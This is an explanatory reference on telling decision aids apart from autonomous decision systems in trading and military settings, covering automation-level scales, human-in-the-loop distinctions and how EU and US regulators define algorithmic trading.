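# Decision aids and autonomous decisions in trading and military systems: how to tell them apart

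## Three kinds of system and how they divide the work with people

Trading firms and armed forces use three kinds of software to work with data. Rule-based analytics calculates figures, a decision aid recommends an action, and an autonomous decision system takes the action itself. On a trading desk, rule-based analytics shows a share's average price over the last fifty days, and a decision aid recommends selling the share. An autonomous system sells it, and the trader reads about the sale afterwards. On a ship, rule-based analytics shows a radar contact's average speed over the last minute. A decision aid marks the contact as a probable threat and recommends firing an interceptor missile, while an autonomous system fires the interceptor.

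Rule-based analytics is software that applies fixed, human-written calculations to data and reports the result. It neither recommends an action nor takes one. Arthur Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the military example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed. The formula is simple, and the same inputs always give the same answer.

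A decision aid ranks, predicts or recommends to inform a choice that a person then makes. In its remarks on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC contrasts a tool that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and recommends long-range artillery as the best response. An officer makes the decision in both cases, but has much less to work out with the second tool.

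Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous decision system chooses among actions and carries one out without a further human decision on that action. People build the system and set its limits, but they don't decide on individual sales or shots.

Military texts call a decision aid a "decision support system", or DSS, but they use the term so loosely that the label is weak evidence of what a product does. Holland Michel's definition includes tools that only display relevant information, so his fuel calculator counts as a DSS although it recommends nothing. His everyday examples also include ride-hailing apps, which have replaced the human dispatchers who used to decide which car to send, so the apps now make that decision themselves.

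Compliance officers at trading firms and weapons reviewers, who check new weapons against the law before an armed force uses them, routinely have to classify systems. A compliance officer might have to approve a new order tool, while a weapons reviewer might have to assess an air-defence console with several operating modes. Duties of testing, supervision and record-keeping depend on the classification. Algorithmic trading and autonomous weapons have separate tests, but nobody can apply either one without first describing what the software does and what it leaves to people.

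### Automatic, autonomous and AI

Sales brochures and news reports often use "automatic", "autonomous" and "AI" interchangeably. "Automatic" means that a process turns input into output without human intervention. "Autonomous", as defined above, describes who decides on an action. "AI" refers to a family of techniques, and its exact definition matters mainly where software has learned its rules from data.

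Whether a system uses AI does not determine whether it is autonomous. A program that sells a trader's holding whenever the market falls below a price the trader has typed in is automatic and uses no AI. It is still autonomous in a limited sense, because nobody decides on the sale at the moment it happens. Software that has learned from thousands of images to recognise tanks, and that prints "tank" on an analyst's screen, is AI but serves as a decision aid. The distinction also applies to weapons. Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, a report of a panel held in The Hague, records the point that AI does not control every autonomous weapon.

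The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), from the US Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, also distinguishes AI from autonomy, treating advances in AI as what drives autonomy. It defines autonomy as the delegation of a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act on it. The software firm Cougaar Software repeats this definition on its website. Under this definition, even a very simple program is autonomous if someone has delegated a decision to it, and sophistication alone doesn't make a program autonomous.

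The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates two everyday senses: self-sufficiency, the ability of a thing to look after itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA gave its early Mars rovers less freedom than their abilities warranted. It did not fully trust them to act independently, and mistakes on Mars were expensive, so a large team of engineers managed the rovers closely from Earth. People can also give a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant.

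Self-directedness is the sense of autonomy that matters for classification. A firm may buy a program that could trade unattended all day but set it to wait for a trader's click on every order. Run this way, the program is a decision aid that also quickly places the orders the trader approves. A careful compliance officer would record that changing this one setting would put the program in a different class.

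Bradshaw and colleagues also warn against treating autonomy as something a machine simply has. A household thermostat looks after itself and directs itself well within a very narrow task, but it fails outdoors in Antarctica. Any description of a system as autonomous therefore needs to include the task and the conditions.

### Two chains from data to action

It is easier to say which tasks a system does when the steps are listed in order. In trading, the steps are signal, investment decision, order, routing, execution and post-trade work. A signal is evidence about the market, such as a price falling below its fifty-day average. The investment decision is the choice to buy or sell something based on the signal. The order turns that choice into an instruction with a size, a price limit and a time. Routing is the choice of exchange or other venue to receive the order. Execution is the trade,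 when the order is matched with a counterparty. Post-trade work includes confirming, recording and settling the trade, and checking how good the price was.

The military counterpart is the targeting cycle, which US forces commonly break into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Find means detecting something that might be a target, fix means establishing where it is, and track means keeping a running estimate of its position and movement. In the target step, a commander decides whether to attack it, with which weapon and under what restrictions. Engage means using the weapon, and assess means working out what it did.

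The parallel between trading and military systems is limited, because a firm can often offset a bad trade with another trade, at a cost, but there is no such remedy for a missile strike. Still, both processes begin with measurements and end with an action and a review of it, and in both, software can do one step while a person does the next. For example, a program may decide which venues to send an order to, but not whether the firm sells. Similarly, a radar may track two hundred aircraft automatically without deciding whether to fire at any of them.

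### The four functions

The chains show where in the work a system sits, but not how much of a given step the software does. To describe that, engineers who study how people work with machines widely use a scheme from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The scheme was meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

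The scheme has four functions:

- Information acquisition is the gathering of data: receiving price feeds, sweeping a radar beam across the sky.
- Information analysis draws something out of the data, such as an average, a forecast or an estimate of where an aircraft is heading.
- Decision selection is the choice of one action from the alternatives, including the alternative of doing nothing.
- Action implementation carries the choice out. It sends the order or launches the interceptor.

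Each function can be automated to its own degree. A navigation app heavily automates the first three, gathering traffic data, analysing it and picking a single best route, but leaves the fourth, steering, entirely to the driver. An ordinary electronic order ticket automates the fourth instead. The trader does the thinking, and when she clicks, the software sends the order to the exchange.

The three kinds of system differ in which stages they carry out. Rule-based analytics only acquires and analyses information. A decision aid also contributes to decision selection by ranking the alternatives or proposing one, but a person makes the final decision. An autonomous decision system both selects and implements a decision without a person intervening. The navigation app is not autonomous in this sense because it selects a route but does not steer, and neither is the order ticket, which sends an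 order without selecting it.

The functions recur at every step of the chain. For example, a fund manager might decide to sell 200,000 shares and hand the job to an execution algorithm, a program that decides how to carry out a sale already decided on. At the investment-decision step, the manager makes the selection herself, perhaps with an aid. At the order step, the program watches the market, estimates how much it can sell without moving the price, picks the size and moment of the next slice, and sends it. At the routing step, it repeats these functions to choose a venue. The sale therefore involves a human decision about whether to sell and several hundred software decisions about how, so saying that a human decided is true but leaves out most of what happened.

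An air-defence console divides the work in a similar way. Radar and computer find, fix and track contacts with little human help. At the targeting step, the software may rank the contacts by threat and propose a weapon for each, and an officer confirms or refuses. If the officer confirms, the launch sequence runs by itself. Six steps and four functions give twenty-four boxes to fill in, but the classification nearly always depends on the decision-selection boxes near the end of the chain, just before a trade or a strike.

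Panellists at the meeting in The Hague made a similar distinction among decision aids. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, separated tools that improve awareness of a situation from tools that reason about possible actions and suggest some. Woodcock reports him as saying that current systems do the first far more easily. His typical example of the first kind is spotting objects in satellite images. Several people handle the result before anyone acts on it, and any of them may catch an error. When a machine selects the action, people have far less chance to do so.

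### The ten levels, and where the person stands

The best-known way to measure that degree is older than the four functions and comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about remotely operated vehicles and mechanical arms, which a person at the surface directs while a computer handles some of the movements. It describes ten ways the person and the computer might divide a decision.

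The table paraphrases Parasuraman and colleagues' 2000 version of the ten levels. The right-hand column illustrates them with a trader who wants to reduce a holding.

| Level | What the computer does | In the trader's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | She works out the order and places it by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists every order she could place |
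| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one recommended order |
| 5 | Executes the suggestion if the person approves | She clicks "accept" and the program sends it |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then executes | The program sends it after ten seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | Executes, then always informs the person | The order goes out and a notice appears |
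| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | She learns of the order if she opens the log |
| 9 | Informs the person only if it decides to | A notice appears if the program's own criteria call for one |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The program trades and gives her neither a say nor a report |

The original 1978 scale differed a little at its lowest levels. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a person does the whole job at these levels until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. That makes sense under water, where a machine has to turn the bolt no matter who decides to turn it. So even the lowest levels involved some automation, in carrying out decisions.

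Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", so it takes no action without her approval. Engineers and soldiers say that such a person is in the loop. At level 6 the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". That person is on the loop, because she watches and can stop the action, but it goes ahead if she does nothing. A person at level 7 is also on the loop if she has a switch that stops whatever the system would do next, though the scale does not include such a switch.

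The boundary between a decision aid and an autonomous decision system therefore runs between levels 5 and 6. Systems must be classified by what they require from a person before they act, and a level 6 system requires nothing. A trader who watches the countdown and lets it finish has made a decision, but the program would have sent the same order if she had been away from her desk. Practice in air traffic control fits this reading. SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety material, places the decision support tools then reaching controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5.

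Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law who spoke at the same panel in The Hague, draws the line at the physical connection instead. She defines a decision-making system as one whose algorithm can link data processing to the use of force, whether or not a human is in the loop. A decision-support system needs a person to turn its output into action. A missile battery at level 5, whose computer will launch once an officer presses the button, is an aid under the first approach but a decision-making system under hers.

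Her dividing line has advantages, since wiring is easier to inspect than the quality of an approval, and engineers can remove an approval step with a software update far more easily than they can connect an analyst's laptop to a launcher. But it puts a battery that waits for an officer's approval before every shot in the same class as one that doesn't, and most people care most about that difference. The definitions used here therefore divide systems by whether a human makes the decision. It would still help reviewers to note whether the software is connected to the trigger, since that shows how little would have to change for it to act without approval.

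### What is wrong with levels

In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force told the Pentagon to give up the debate over levels of autonomy. Military services had been spending time and money on defining the levels, then using them as development plans in which a vehicle would advance from one level to the next. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the task force's retired senior officers, technologists and academics unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems.

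The task force's main complaint was that a level is a poor description of a whole machine. A mission's functions change as it goes along, many of them run at the same time, and each may be split differently between person and computer at any given moment. A warship on patrol, for example, might track everything in range by radar without human help but need an officer's approval to launch a missile. If a dozen incoming missiles appeared at once, the captain might switch the close-range guns to fire by themselves, then switch them back twenty minutes later, so no single level would describe the ship or even the guns. Similarly, a trading program might trade freely in a calm market but stop to ask for approval once prices move by more than a set amount.

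Office software can also operate at more than one level. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) surveys data-analysis programs that share the initiative with their users, and still sorts them by the ten levels. It found only five of the levels in use. One of the programs operates at different levels because one of its modules offers the user only a single suggestion.

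Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that the levels are not always in order, since it can be unclear whether one action is "higher" than another. They add that levels encourage people to believe a machine can take over a piece of work and leave everything around it unchanged. The ten-step table gives some support to the first point, because levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterward, which is more a matter of reporting than of deciding.

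In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes a different criticism of the scale. He argues that using a single scale means assuming that more automation leaves people with less control. He would measure the two separately, and he wants designers to aim for high levels of both. An execution algorithm can illustrate his point. It may place hundreds of orders a minute while the trader sets its limits, watches its progress and changes its instructions whenever she likes. She has handed over many small decisions but arguably controls the sale better than she could by hand.

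These are good objections to giving a system one number, but they apply much less to describing it function by function. The task force objected that each function can have a different allocation at a given time, which can only be shown by listing the functions and who performs each. Its criticism of the original scale was also milder than its advice suggests. It held that the levels were meant to describe what was happening in a system, and that people had misread them as milestones for building one. Used as a description, "level 5" is still handy shorthand for how one function works in one mode. The warship's record would then have several lines, listing tracking as automatic in every mode and gunfire as needing approval in the normal mode but not in the emergency mode.

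Such a record takes longer to write than a number, and somebody has to redo it whenever the system gains a mode. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with Kaber that models of types and levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what observers see. That doubt also applies to the four functions, which belong to the same family of models. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves held that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. An officer whose box reads "approves each launch" may study the evidence for a minute or press the button in half a second, and the entry would be the same. The function-by-function record is reliable about which tasks the designers gave to whom, but somebody has to watch the officer to learn how she performs hers.

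## Classifying a trading tool

To write such a record for a trading tool, a compliance officer can start by tracing a single order from the decision to trade to the last sale and noting who set each parameter: whether to place the order, its price, size and timing, and how to handle it afterwards. European Union law classifies trading by the same parameters, so with a careful trace she can also answer most of the legal question.

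### Tracing one order

Suppose a trader wants to sell 100,000 shares priced at about €10 each. Offering them all at once would push the price down, because only a few buyers are waiting at any moment. She therefore uses a volume-participation algorithm, a program that keeps its sales at a fixed proportion of the total trading volume in that share. She enters the share, the quantity, a rate of 10% and a minimum price of €9.80, and starts the program at ten o'clock.

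Over the next five minutes 50,000 shares change hands, including the algorithm's own sales. The algorithm sells ten per cent of that, or 5,000 shares. It sends out orders of, say, 250 shares as the market's total rises. It offers most of them at €10.02, the lowest price any seller is asking, and waits for buyers. After four minutes the market has traded 40,000 shares and the algorithm should have sold 4,000, but it has sold only 3,500. It cancels two waiting orders and sells those 500 shares immediately to buyers bidding €10.00. Catching up costs two cents a share, or €10 in total.

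The trader did not choose these prices, sizes or moments, or when the sale would end. At a rate of 10%, a million shares have to trade in the market before she has sold her 100,000. That takes 100 minutes if 50,000 shares trade every five minutes, but more than four hours if trading slows to 20,000 shares every five minutes. If trading doubles, the algorithm sells twice as fast, even when the extra volume comes from other people rushing to sell.

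The trader may not know that "10% of volume" can be calculated in two ways. In the example, the 50,000 shares included the algorithm's own sales. If the program instead counts only other people's trades, and those come to 50,000, then selling 5,000 brings the total to 55,000 and the algorithm's share is about 9.1%. To reach 10% of the total, it would have to sell *x* shares, where *x* / (50,000 + *x*) = 0.10, or about 5,556. A developer chose the program's method, perhaps years earlier, so the officer may have to ask the developer as well as the trader.

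A market-making program works differently because nobody gives it a sale to carry out. It offers to buy and sell the same share throughout the day and earns the difference between the two prices. It might bid €10.00 for 1,000 shares while offering 1,000 at €10.02. When somebody buys the 1,000 shares, the program needs to replace them, so it raises both prices by a cent to make it more likely that the next person to trade will sell to it. If it buys 1,000 shares back at €10.01, it has made €10. People at the firm choose which shares the program may trade, cap its position and can switch it off. The program sets every parameter of every order within those limits.

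| Order parameter | Volume-participation sale | Market-making program |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy or sell | Trader | Program |
| Total quantity | Trader | Program, up to the firm's position limit |
| Whether to send a particular order | Algorithm | Program |
| Size of that order | Algorithm | Program |
| Price | Algorithm, at or above the trader's minimum | Program |
| Timing | Algorithm, once the trader has pressed start | Program |
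| Handling after submission | Algorithm | Program |

The price row is the easiest to get wrong. The trader typed €9.80 as a limit, and the algorithm chose €10.02 and €10.00 within it. Recording the price as "set by trader" would therefore be a mistake. It would be correct if the program always offered the shares at exactly the price she typed.

### The EU definition, phrase by phrase

Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the EU directive that governs investment firms and trading venues, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, quotes this core of the definition in *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), one of its published answers to questions about the rules. The full definition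 also lists some parameters and four exclusions.

The definition covers "trading in financial instruments", which include shares, bonds and futures but not a cargo of wheat. The law firm CMS writes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, its commentary on guidance that ESMA issued in 2026, that the duties attached to the definition concern instruments traded on venues such as exchanges, and the controls on orders sent there. Wholesale energy has its own rules on algorithmic trading, so the same program may fall under a different law when a firm uses it to trade something else.

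A **"computer algorithm"** can be very simple. In *Algorithmic trading* (2016), another published answer, ESMA held that a firm was engaged in algorithmic trading when it ran a program with only a few processes, such as one that copies a venue's prices into its own quotes.

ESMA deleted that question on 21 October 2026 as part of a wider review of its answers. It said that some answers were no longer relevant and that its briefings and opinions already covered some of the same issues, according to EconoTimes' *ESMA Revises EU Market Guidance as It Removes Obsolete Q&As* (2026). That overlap probably explains this deletion, because ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published on 26 February, sets no minimum level of complexity.

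In that briefing, ESMA counts a program's rules as an algorithm only if they "autonomously" set at least one parameter of an order. Calculating a fifty-day average is not an algorithm under this definition because it sets no order parameter, though a programmer would call it one. ESMA also uses "autonomously" differently from the rest of this reference, applying it to a program that works out a value by itself even if a person must approve the order before it goes out.

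**"Automatically determines individual parameters of orders."** The directive's examples are whether to initiate the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The list is open, since it is introduced by "such as". On ESMA's reading, one parameter is enough. The briefing adds activities that firms might not think of as setting parameters, including choosing between execution strategies, rebalancing a portfolio by rule, and changing how a program trades when losses reach a set point. The simple program described earlier sells a holding when the market falls below a price the trader has typed in. It probably meets this part of the test because it starts the order, even though the trader chose the trigger and the quantity.

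**"How to manage the order after its submission."** Trading can become algorithmic even after a person has set every parameter of an order herself. Suppose a trader enters an order to sell 5,000 shares at €10.02, and software lowers the price to €10.01 when nobody buys. The software has then set one of the order's parameters, its price.

The definition excludes systems that firms use only to route orders to venues, to process orders without determining any trading parameter, to confirm orders, or to process completed trades. A program that emails the client to confirm a sale, or passes the details on for settlement, is outside the definition however automated it is.

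The word "only" makes the exclusions much narrower. In its 2022 answer, ESMA considered software that splits orders before sending them to venues, or redirects the unsold part to another venue. It concluded that this was algorithmic trading, since a pure router changes no component of the order, including its size. The participation algorithm in the example also routes orders, but the exclusion doesn't cover it because it chooses sizes, prices and times as well.

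### What "limited or no human intervention" means

The hardest phrase to apply is "limited or no" human intervention. Many firms require a trader to authorise orders before they are sent, and such a firm could argue that the phrase doesn't describe its software, since no order goes out without a human decision.

ESMA rejects this argument in the 2026 briefing. It acknowledges that firms rely on people to control trading and its risks, and that a trader may have to authorise orders individually or in batches. But in its view, an algorithm has still determined parameters of the order, even if a person authorises it. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets anything about the order beyond its venue.

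The firm's argument has some support in the text. "Limited" is a word of degree, which suggests that substantial enough intervention takes the trading outside the definition. Under ESMA's reading, the phrase about human intervention adds almost nothing. If a person really sets every parameter, no algorithm has "automatically determined" one, so the trading already falls outside the definition. Lawyers generally resist a reading that makes part of a law redundant.

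ESMA can answer with Article 18 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which is binding. The European Commission defined the phrase there when it filled in the details of MiFID II. Under that article, human intervention is limited or absent where an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders, following parameters fixed in advance. In the most obvious version of the firm's argument, a trader approves a sale at the start and an algorithm then chooses prices and times for two hours. That version fails because the article covers automated decisions "at any stage", and the software makes its decisions at a different stage from the trader's approval.

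Article 18 is less clear when the trader's approval comes last. Suppose a program proposes selling 5,000 shares at €10.02 and does nothing until the trader accepts. Whether it has "made a decision" depends on whether proposing a price counts as deciding it. In ordinary speech, the person who accepts or refuses a colleague's suggested price is the one who decides. The program is at level 5 on the ten-level scale, where nothing happens without approval, so it is a decision aid by the definitions used here. ESMA nevertheless treats the resulting trade as algorithmic.

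The best argument for ESMA's position here is that the rules are meant to address the risks of a computer determining the wrong order parameters, which could disrupt the market. A misplaced decimal point does the same damage whether or not somebody clicked "accept" first. A trader who authorises four hundred orders together is also unlikely to have examined each price, and if that approval exempted the orders, a firm could escape the rules by adding a button. These are good reasons to control such orders, but they are weaker evidence that "limited" in the directive was meant to cover a trader who checks every order carefully.

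The briefing's wording isn't entirely consistent either. ESMA says that the exclusion for order processing covers only cases where human intervention takes place in determining all the individual parameters. A trader who reviews the proposed price, size and timing one by one, and can change each, has arguably intervened in determining all three. ESMA's earlier remark about authorisation suggests that it wouldn't accept this argument, but the two passages are harder to reconcile because ESMA doesn't say how much work a person must do on a parameter to have determined it.

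Law firms reacted to the guidance with some caution. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* warns clients that the rules could catch seemingly basic automated order processing even where a person must authorise the orders. ESMA says that professional trading without computer algorithms is now the exception, and that firms authorised to deal on their own account are most likely engaged in algorithmic trading. CMS questions this inference and replies that many buy-side investment firms, such as fund managers, have no direct connection to a trading venue. These firms may use a lot of software without sending any orders to an exchange themselves.

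CMS also finds it unclear how ESMA's approach to chains of firms would work in practice. When one firm's algorithm starts an order and another firm executes it, ESMA's briefing treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading. Read literally, that could include a broker whose staff execute the order entirely by hand, because a client's algorithm started it. CMS suggests ESMA may have meant only outsourced trading. ESMA says the rules apply to both firms when both trade algorithmically.

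If firm A transmits a client's order to firm B without any algorithmic activity of its own, B's use of algorithms doesn't mean that A trades algorithmically, according to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016). This answer is separate from the one about simple programs, which has the same title. The compliance officer therefore needs to know which company runs the software as well as what it does.

The briefing isn't binding, and firms need not explain departures from it. A court could read the directive more narrowly. But ESMA encourages national regulators to use the briefing when they authorise and inspect firms, so a firm that relies on the narrower reading should expect to defend it. That will be difficult if its traders mostly accept what the software proposes, and much easier if the software leaves the order form blank for them to fill in.

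### Investment decisions and execution

EU rules also distinguish investment decision algorithms, which decide what to buy or sell, from execution algorithms. *RTS 6* (September 2015), a draft of the EU's technical standard for firms that trade algorithmically, describes execution algorithms as optimising order execution by automatically generating and submitting orders "once the investment decision has been taken".

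The volume-participation algorithm is purely an execution algorithm, because the trader, or the fund manager who instructed her, had already decided to sell. A market-making program both decides whether to buy or sell and composes the order. Other programs only make the decision. For example, a fund might run a model every evening that lists shares to buy, and give the list to a dealer who places each order by hand the next morning.

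The draft excludes such a model from the testing requirements if people execute all of its orders without automation. It bases what firms should test on an algorithm's potential effect on orderly trading, and a list that a dealer works through by hand is unlikely to flood an exchange with orders.

This exclusion makes the fund's model hard to classify. The model would not normally need an exclusion from testing if it were outside algorithmic trading altogether, which suggests that the drafters thought it could be inside. ESMA's 2026 briefing also suggests this, since its examples of activities that determine trading parameters include quantitative models that influence the parameters but take no direct part in execution. But if the list only names shares, and the dealer chooses every price, size and time, the model looks much more like a source of ideas. The answer seems to depend on how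 much of each order the list specifies. If it says "buy 4,000 Siemens at €210 or less before noon" rather than just "buy Siemens", the dealer has very little left to decide.

Under the EU's transaction reporting rules, firms must also tell their regulators which person or algorithm within the firm made the investment decision and, in a separate field, which was responsible for execution. The firm gives each algorithm its own code and uses it consistently. In the example, the first field would name the trader or fund manager and the second would contain the participation algorithm's code. A market-making firm would normally enter its program's code in both. A broker that only carries out a client's instruction leaves the first field empty, because nobody at the broker decided to sell. Trading venues hold similar information about the orders their members send. ESMA said in its 2022 answer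 that firms should flag orders executed through automated slicing as algorithmic in these records.

The records can help check a classification, but they don't replace the trace. When a person and an algorithm both take part in execution, the firm uses preset criteria to decide which was primarily responsible and reports only that one. A trade that ESMA would call algorithmic can therefore appear under a trader's name. Conversely, the reporting rules count the choice of venue as part of execution, so an algorithm's code may appear in the execution field even if the algorithm only routed orders, which the definition of algorithmic trading excludes.

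### The United States

American law has no single category that corresponds to algorithmic trading in MiFID II, and each regulator has chosen its own point at which to regulate. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures and many other derivatives. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, supervise shares.

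The CFTC came close to adopting a general definition in Regulation AT (short for "automated trading"), which it proposed in November 2015. The rule would have covered orders on futures exchanges where a computer determined whether to place, change or cancel an order, or made almost any other decision about it, including its price, quantity, timing, venue or division into smaller parts. Because the list included venue, the rule would have covered pure routers, which the EU definition excludes. The main exception was for orders where a person typed in every parameter by hand and left no discretion to a computer.

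That exception is close to how ESMA interpreted MiFID II ten years later. An order that a program fills in and a trader accepts with a click would probably not have qualified for it, because the trader didn't type the parameters. The CFTC wrote the rule into its definition, while ESMA has to derive it from the directive's looser phrase "limited or no human intervention".

Regulation AT never came into force. Much of the opposition was to its requirements for firms, above all that they keep the source code of their algorithms available for government inspection without a subpoena. Trading firms regard that code as their most valuable secret. In 2016 the CFTC revised the proposal so that fewer traders would have to register and staff would need the commission's approval to demand code, but objections continued. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020.

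In December 2020 the CFTC adopted three principles for electronic trading. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions associated with electronic trading. They must subject all electronic orders to pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits that an order must pass before it reaches the market. They must also promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Exchanges can follow these principles without deciding whether an algorithm composed a particular order. An order that a farmer's cooperative types in by hand goes through the exchange's controls, just as a market maker's automated order does. The SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to have risk controls, also applies to orders from both people and programs.

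This approach avoids the argument about clicks and approvals. Pre-trade controls are meant to keep bad orders from reaching the market, whether a person or software enters them. But the principles don't give regulators a ready way to identify the firms or people whose software makes decisions. For shares, FINRA partly fills that gap by looking at who builds the software.

Since January 2017, FINRA has required anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy to register as a securities trader and pass the qualifying examination. The same applies to those who supervise or direct that work from day to day. "Primarily responsible" usually means the lead developer, not every programmer on the team. The reasoning is that a person who writes the rules by which a program trades is in effect trading, and should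 know the law on market manipulation as a trader does.

FINRA defines an algorithmic trading strategy as an automated system that generates or routes orders, or messages about orders such as cancellations. The definition excludes a system that receives whole orders and only routes them to a market. In a 2016 notice to firms, FINRA explained that a program that only generates trading ideas or suggests how to allocate investments doesn't count either, unless it can automatically turn those ideas into orders. Programs that do count include those that divide large orders to reduce their effect on the price and those that trade more or less aggressively as volume changes, and the participation algorithm fits both descriptions.

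FINRA's test is whether a system can produce or send orders, while ESMA's is whether it sets the orders' parameters. The two tests usually give the same result, but they can differ for a tool that recommends a complete order and then waits for a person to act on it.

### Five common tools

The table applies the three approaches to five common tools. The second column uses this reference's definitions, which are based on whether a person makes the final choice. The third column follows ESMA's 2026 reading, and the fourth uses FINRA's definition of a strategy.

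| Tool | Kind of system | EU algorithmic trading? | FINRA algorithmic trading strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price alert | Rule-based analytics | No, if execution isn't algorithmic | No |
| Screen that proposes price and size for a trader to click | Decision aid | Yes, but contestable | Unclear |
| Volume-participation algorithm | Autonomous in placing each small order | Yes | Yes |
| Venue router that changes nothing else | Autonomous in choosing the venue | No | No, if it forwards whole orders |
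| Market-making program | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |

A price alert that sounds a tone when a share falls below €9.90 only informs the trader, who decides what to do. In *Algorithmic trading* (2017), ESMA said using algorithms that only inform a trader of an investment opportunity isn't algorithmic trading, "provided that the execution is not algorithmic". AFME, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks, agreed when ESMA later consulted on the rules.

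If a trader hears the alert tone and uses a participation algorithm to make the sale, the trading is algorithmic, even though the alert hasn't changed.

An alert's content can also move it towards the boundary. "Siemens below €210" reports a fact, while "Siemens looks cheap" is a recommendation, which makes the tool a decision aid but probably still leaves it outside the EU definition. "Buy 4,000 Siemens at €209.50" contains most of an order. According to ESMA, alerts are exempt because the algorithm determines none of the order's parameters, which is no longer clearly true of an alert that gives a price and a quantity. The briefing also treats analysis of market data "to determine whether and how to trade" as setting parameters, and a firm that ignored the exemption could stretch this to cover any good alert. The most sensible way to read this passage alongside the exemption is to ask whether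 the trader still has to work out the order herself.

**The screen with a proposed order** is the most contestable of the five. It functions as a decision aid, because no order is sent until the trader clicks. ESMA reads the directive as making this algorithmic trading, because the program worked out the price and size, but the directive's wording also allows the opposite reading.

Small differences in design matter a great deal to how a trading tool is classified. One screen fills in the order form, and the trader clicks "send". Another shows the same price in a corner but leaves the form blank, so the trader has to type a price, which may or may not be the suggested one. Both screens give her the same information, but it is much easier to say that she determined the price if she typed it. A compliance officer should note which design the firm uses and how often traders change the suggested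 values, because both facts are evidence of whether a person set the parameters.

FINRA's answer is uncertain for a different reason. The screen prepares an order and is connected to the market, so it does more than generate ideas, but it can't send the order automatically. A firm could reasonably argue that the trader generates the order by clicking, and FINRA could reasonably reply that the system generated it and the trader only released it.

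Using the volume-participation algorithm almost certainly counts as algorithmic trading. ESMA lists the slicing of large orders among the activities that become algorithmic trading when a firm automates them, and the trader's choice of quantity, rate and minimum price doesn't change that. It is harder to tell which firm is trading algorithmically. If the trader's firm runs the program itself, that firm is, even if it bought the program from a supplier. If she sends the whole order to a broker and the broker runs the program, ESMA's 2016 answer on transmitting orders suggests that only the broker is. The difference is hard to see on a typical trader's screen, because the button for her own firm's algorithm may look just like the button for the broker's.

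A venue router sends an order to whichever exchange shows the best price. Because it makes that choice and carries it out without asking anyone, it is an autonomous decision system in this report's terms, though one with a very narrow task. EU law nevertheless excludes it from the definition of algorithmic trading, provided that it does nothing else. The EU's rules on direct electronic access, under which a client sends orders to a venue through a member's connection, make the same distinction. *Direct Electronic Access (DEA)*, a glossary page that reproduces those rules, singles out arrangements that determine parameters "other than the venue or venues".

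In practice, routers often do more than route orders. If a router receives an order for 5,000 shares and sends 3,000 to one exchange and 2,000 to another, it has changed the size of the orders that reach the market, which ESMA's 2022 answer treats as algorithmic trading. If it waits to see how many shares sell on the first exchange and then moves the rest, it is managing the order after submission, which the briefing also lists. FINRA's exclusion is similarly limited to orders that the router receives whole and only routes.

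A router that sends the same order to several exchanges is a less settled case. ESMA answered this question in *Automated Order Router (AOR) and algorithmic trading* (2016), but deleted the answer on 21 October 2026. The directive allows routing to "one or more" venues, so using several doesn't by itself take a router outside the exclusion. But if the router sends an order to sell 5,000 shares to each of three exchanges, the client could end up selling 15,000. To prevent that, software has to cancel the other orders as soon as one succeeds, which means it is managing the orders as well as routing them.

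The briefing treats choosing a venue by cost, speed or quality of execution as determining a parameter when the choice goes "beyond simple routing", but doesn't say where simple routing ends. Almost every router compares costs, so if the phrase covered all such comparisons, the exclusion would apply to almost no routers. A firm whose router doesn't change the price, size or timing of orders can cite the directive's text to claim the exclusion, however sophisticated the router's comparison of venues.

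A market-making program that quotes prices all day by itself is autonomous by function and algorithmic under both EU and FINRA definitions. It remains both even when a person watches it and can switch it off, because it doesn't need approval for any order.

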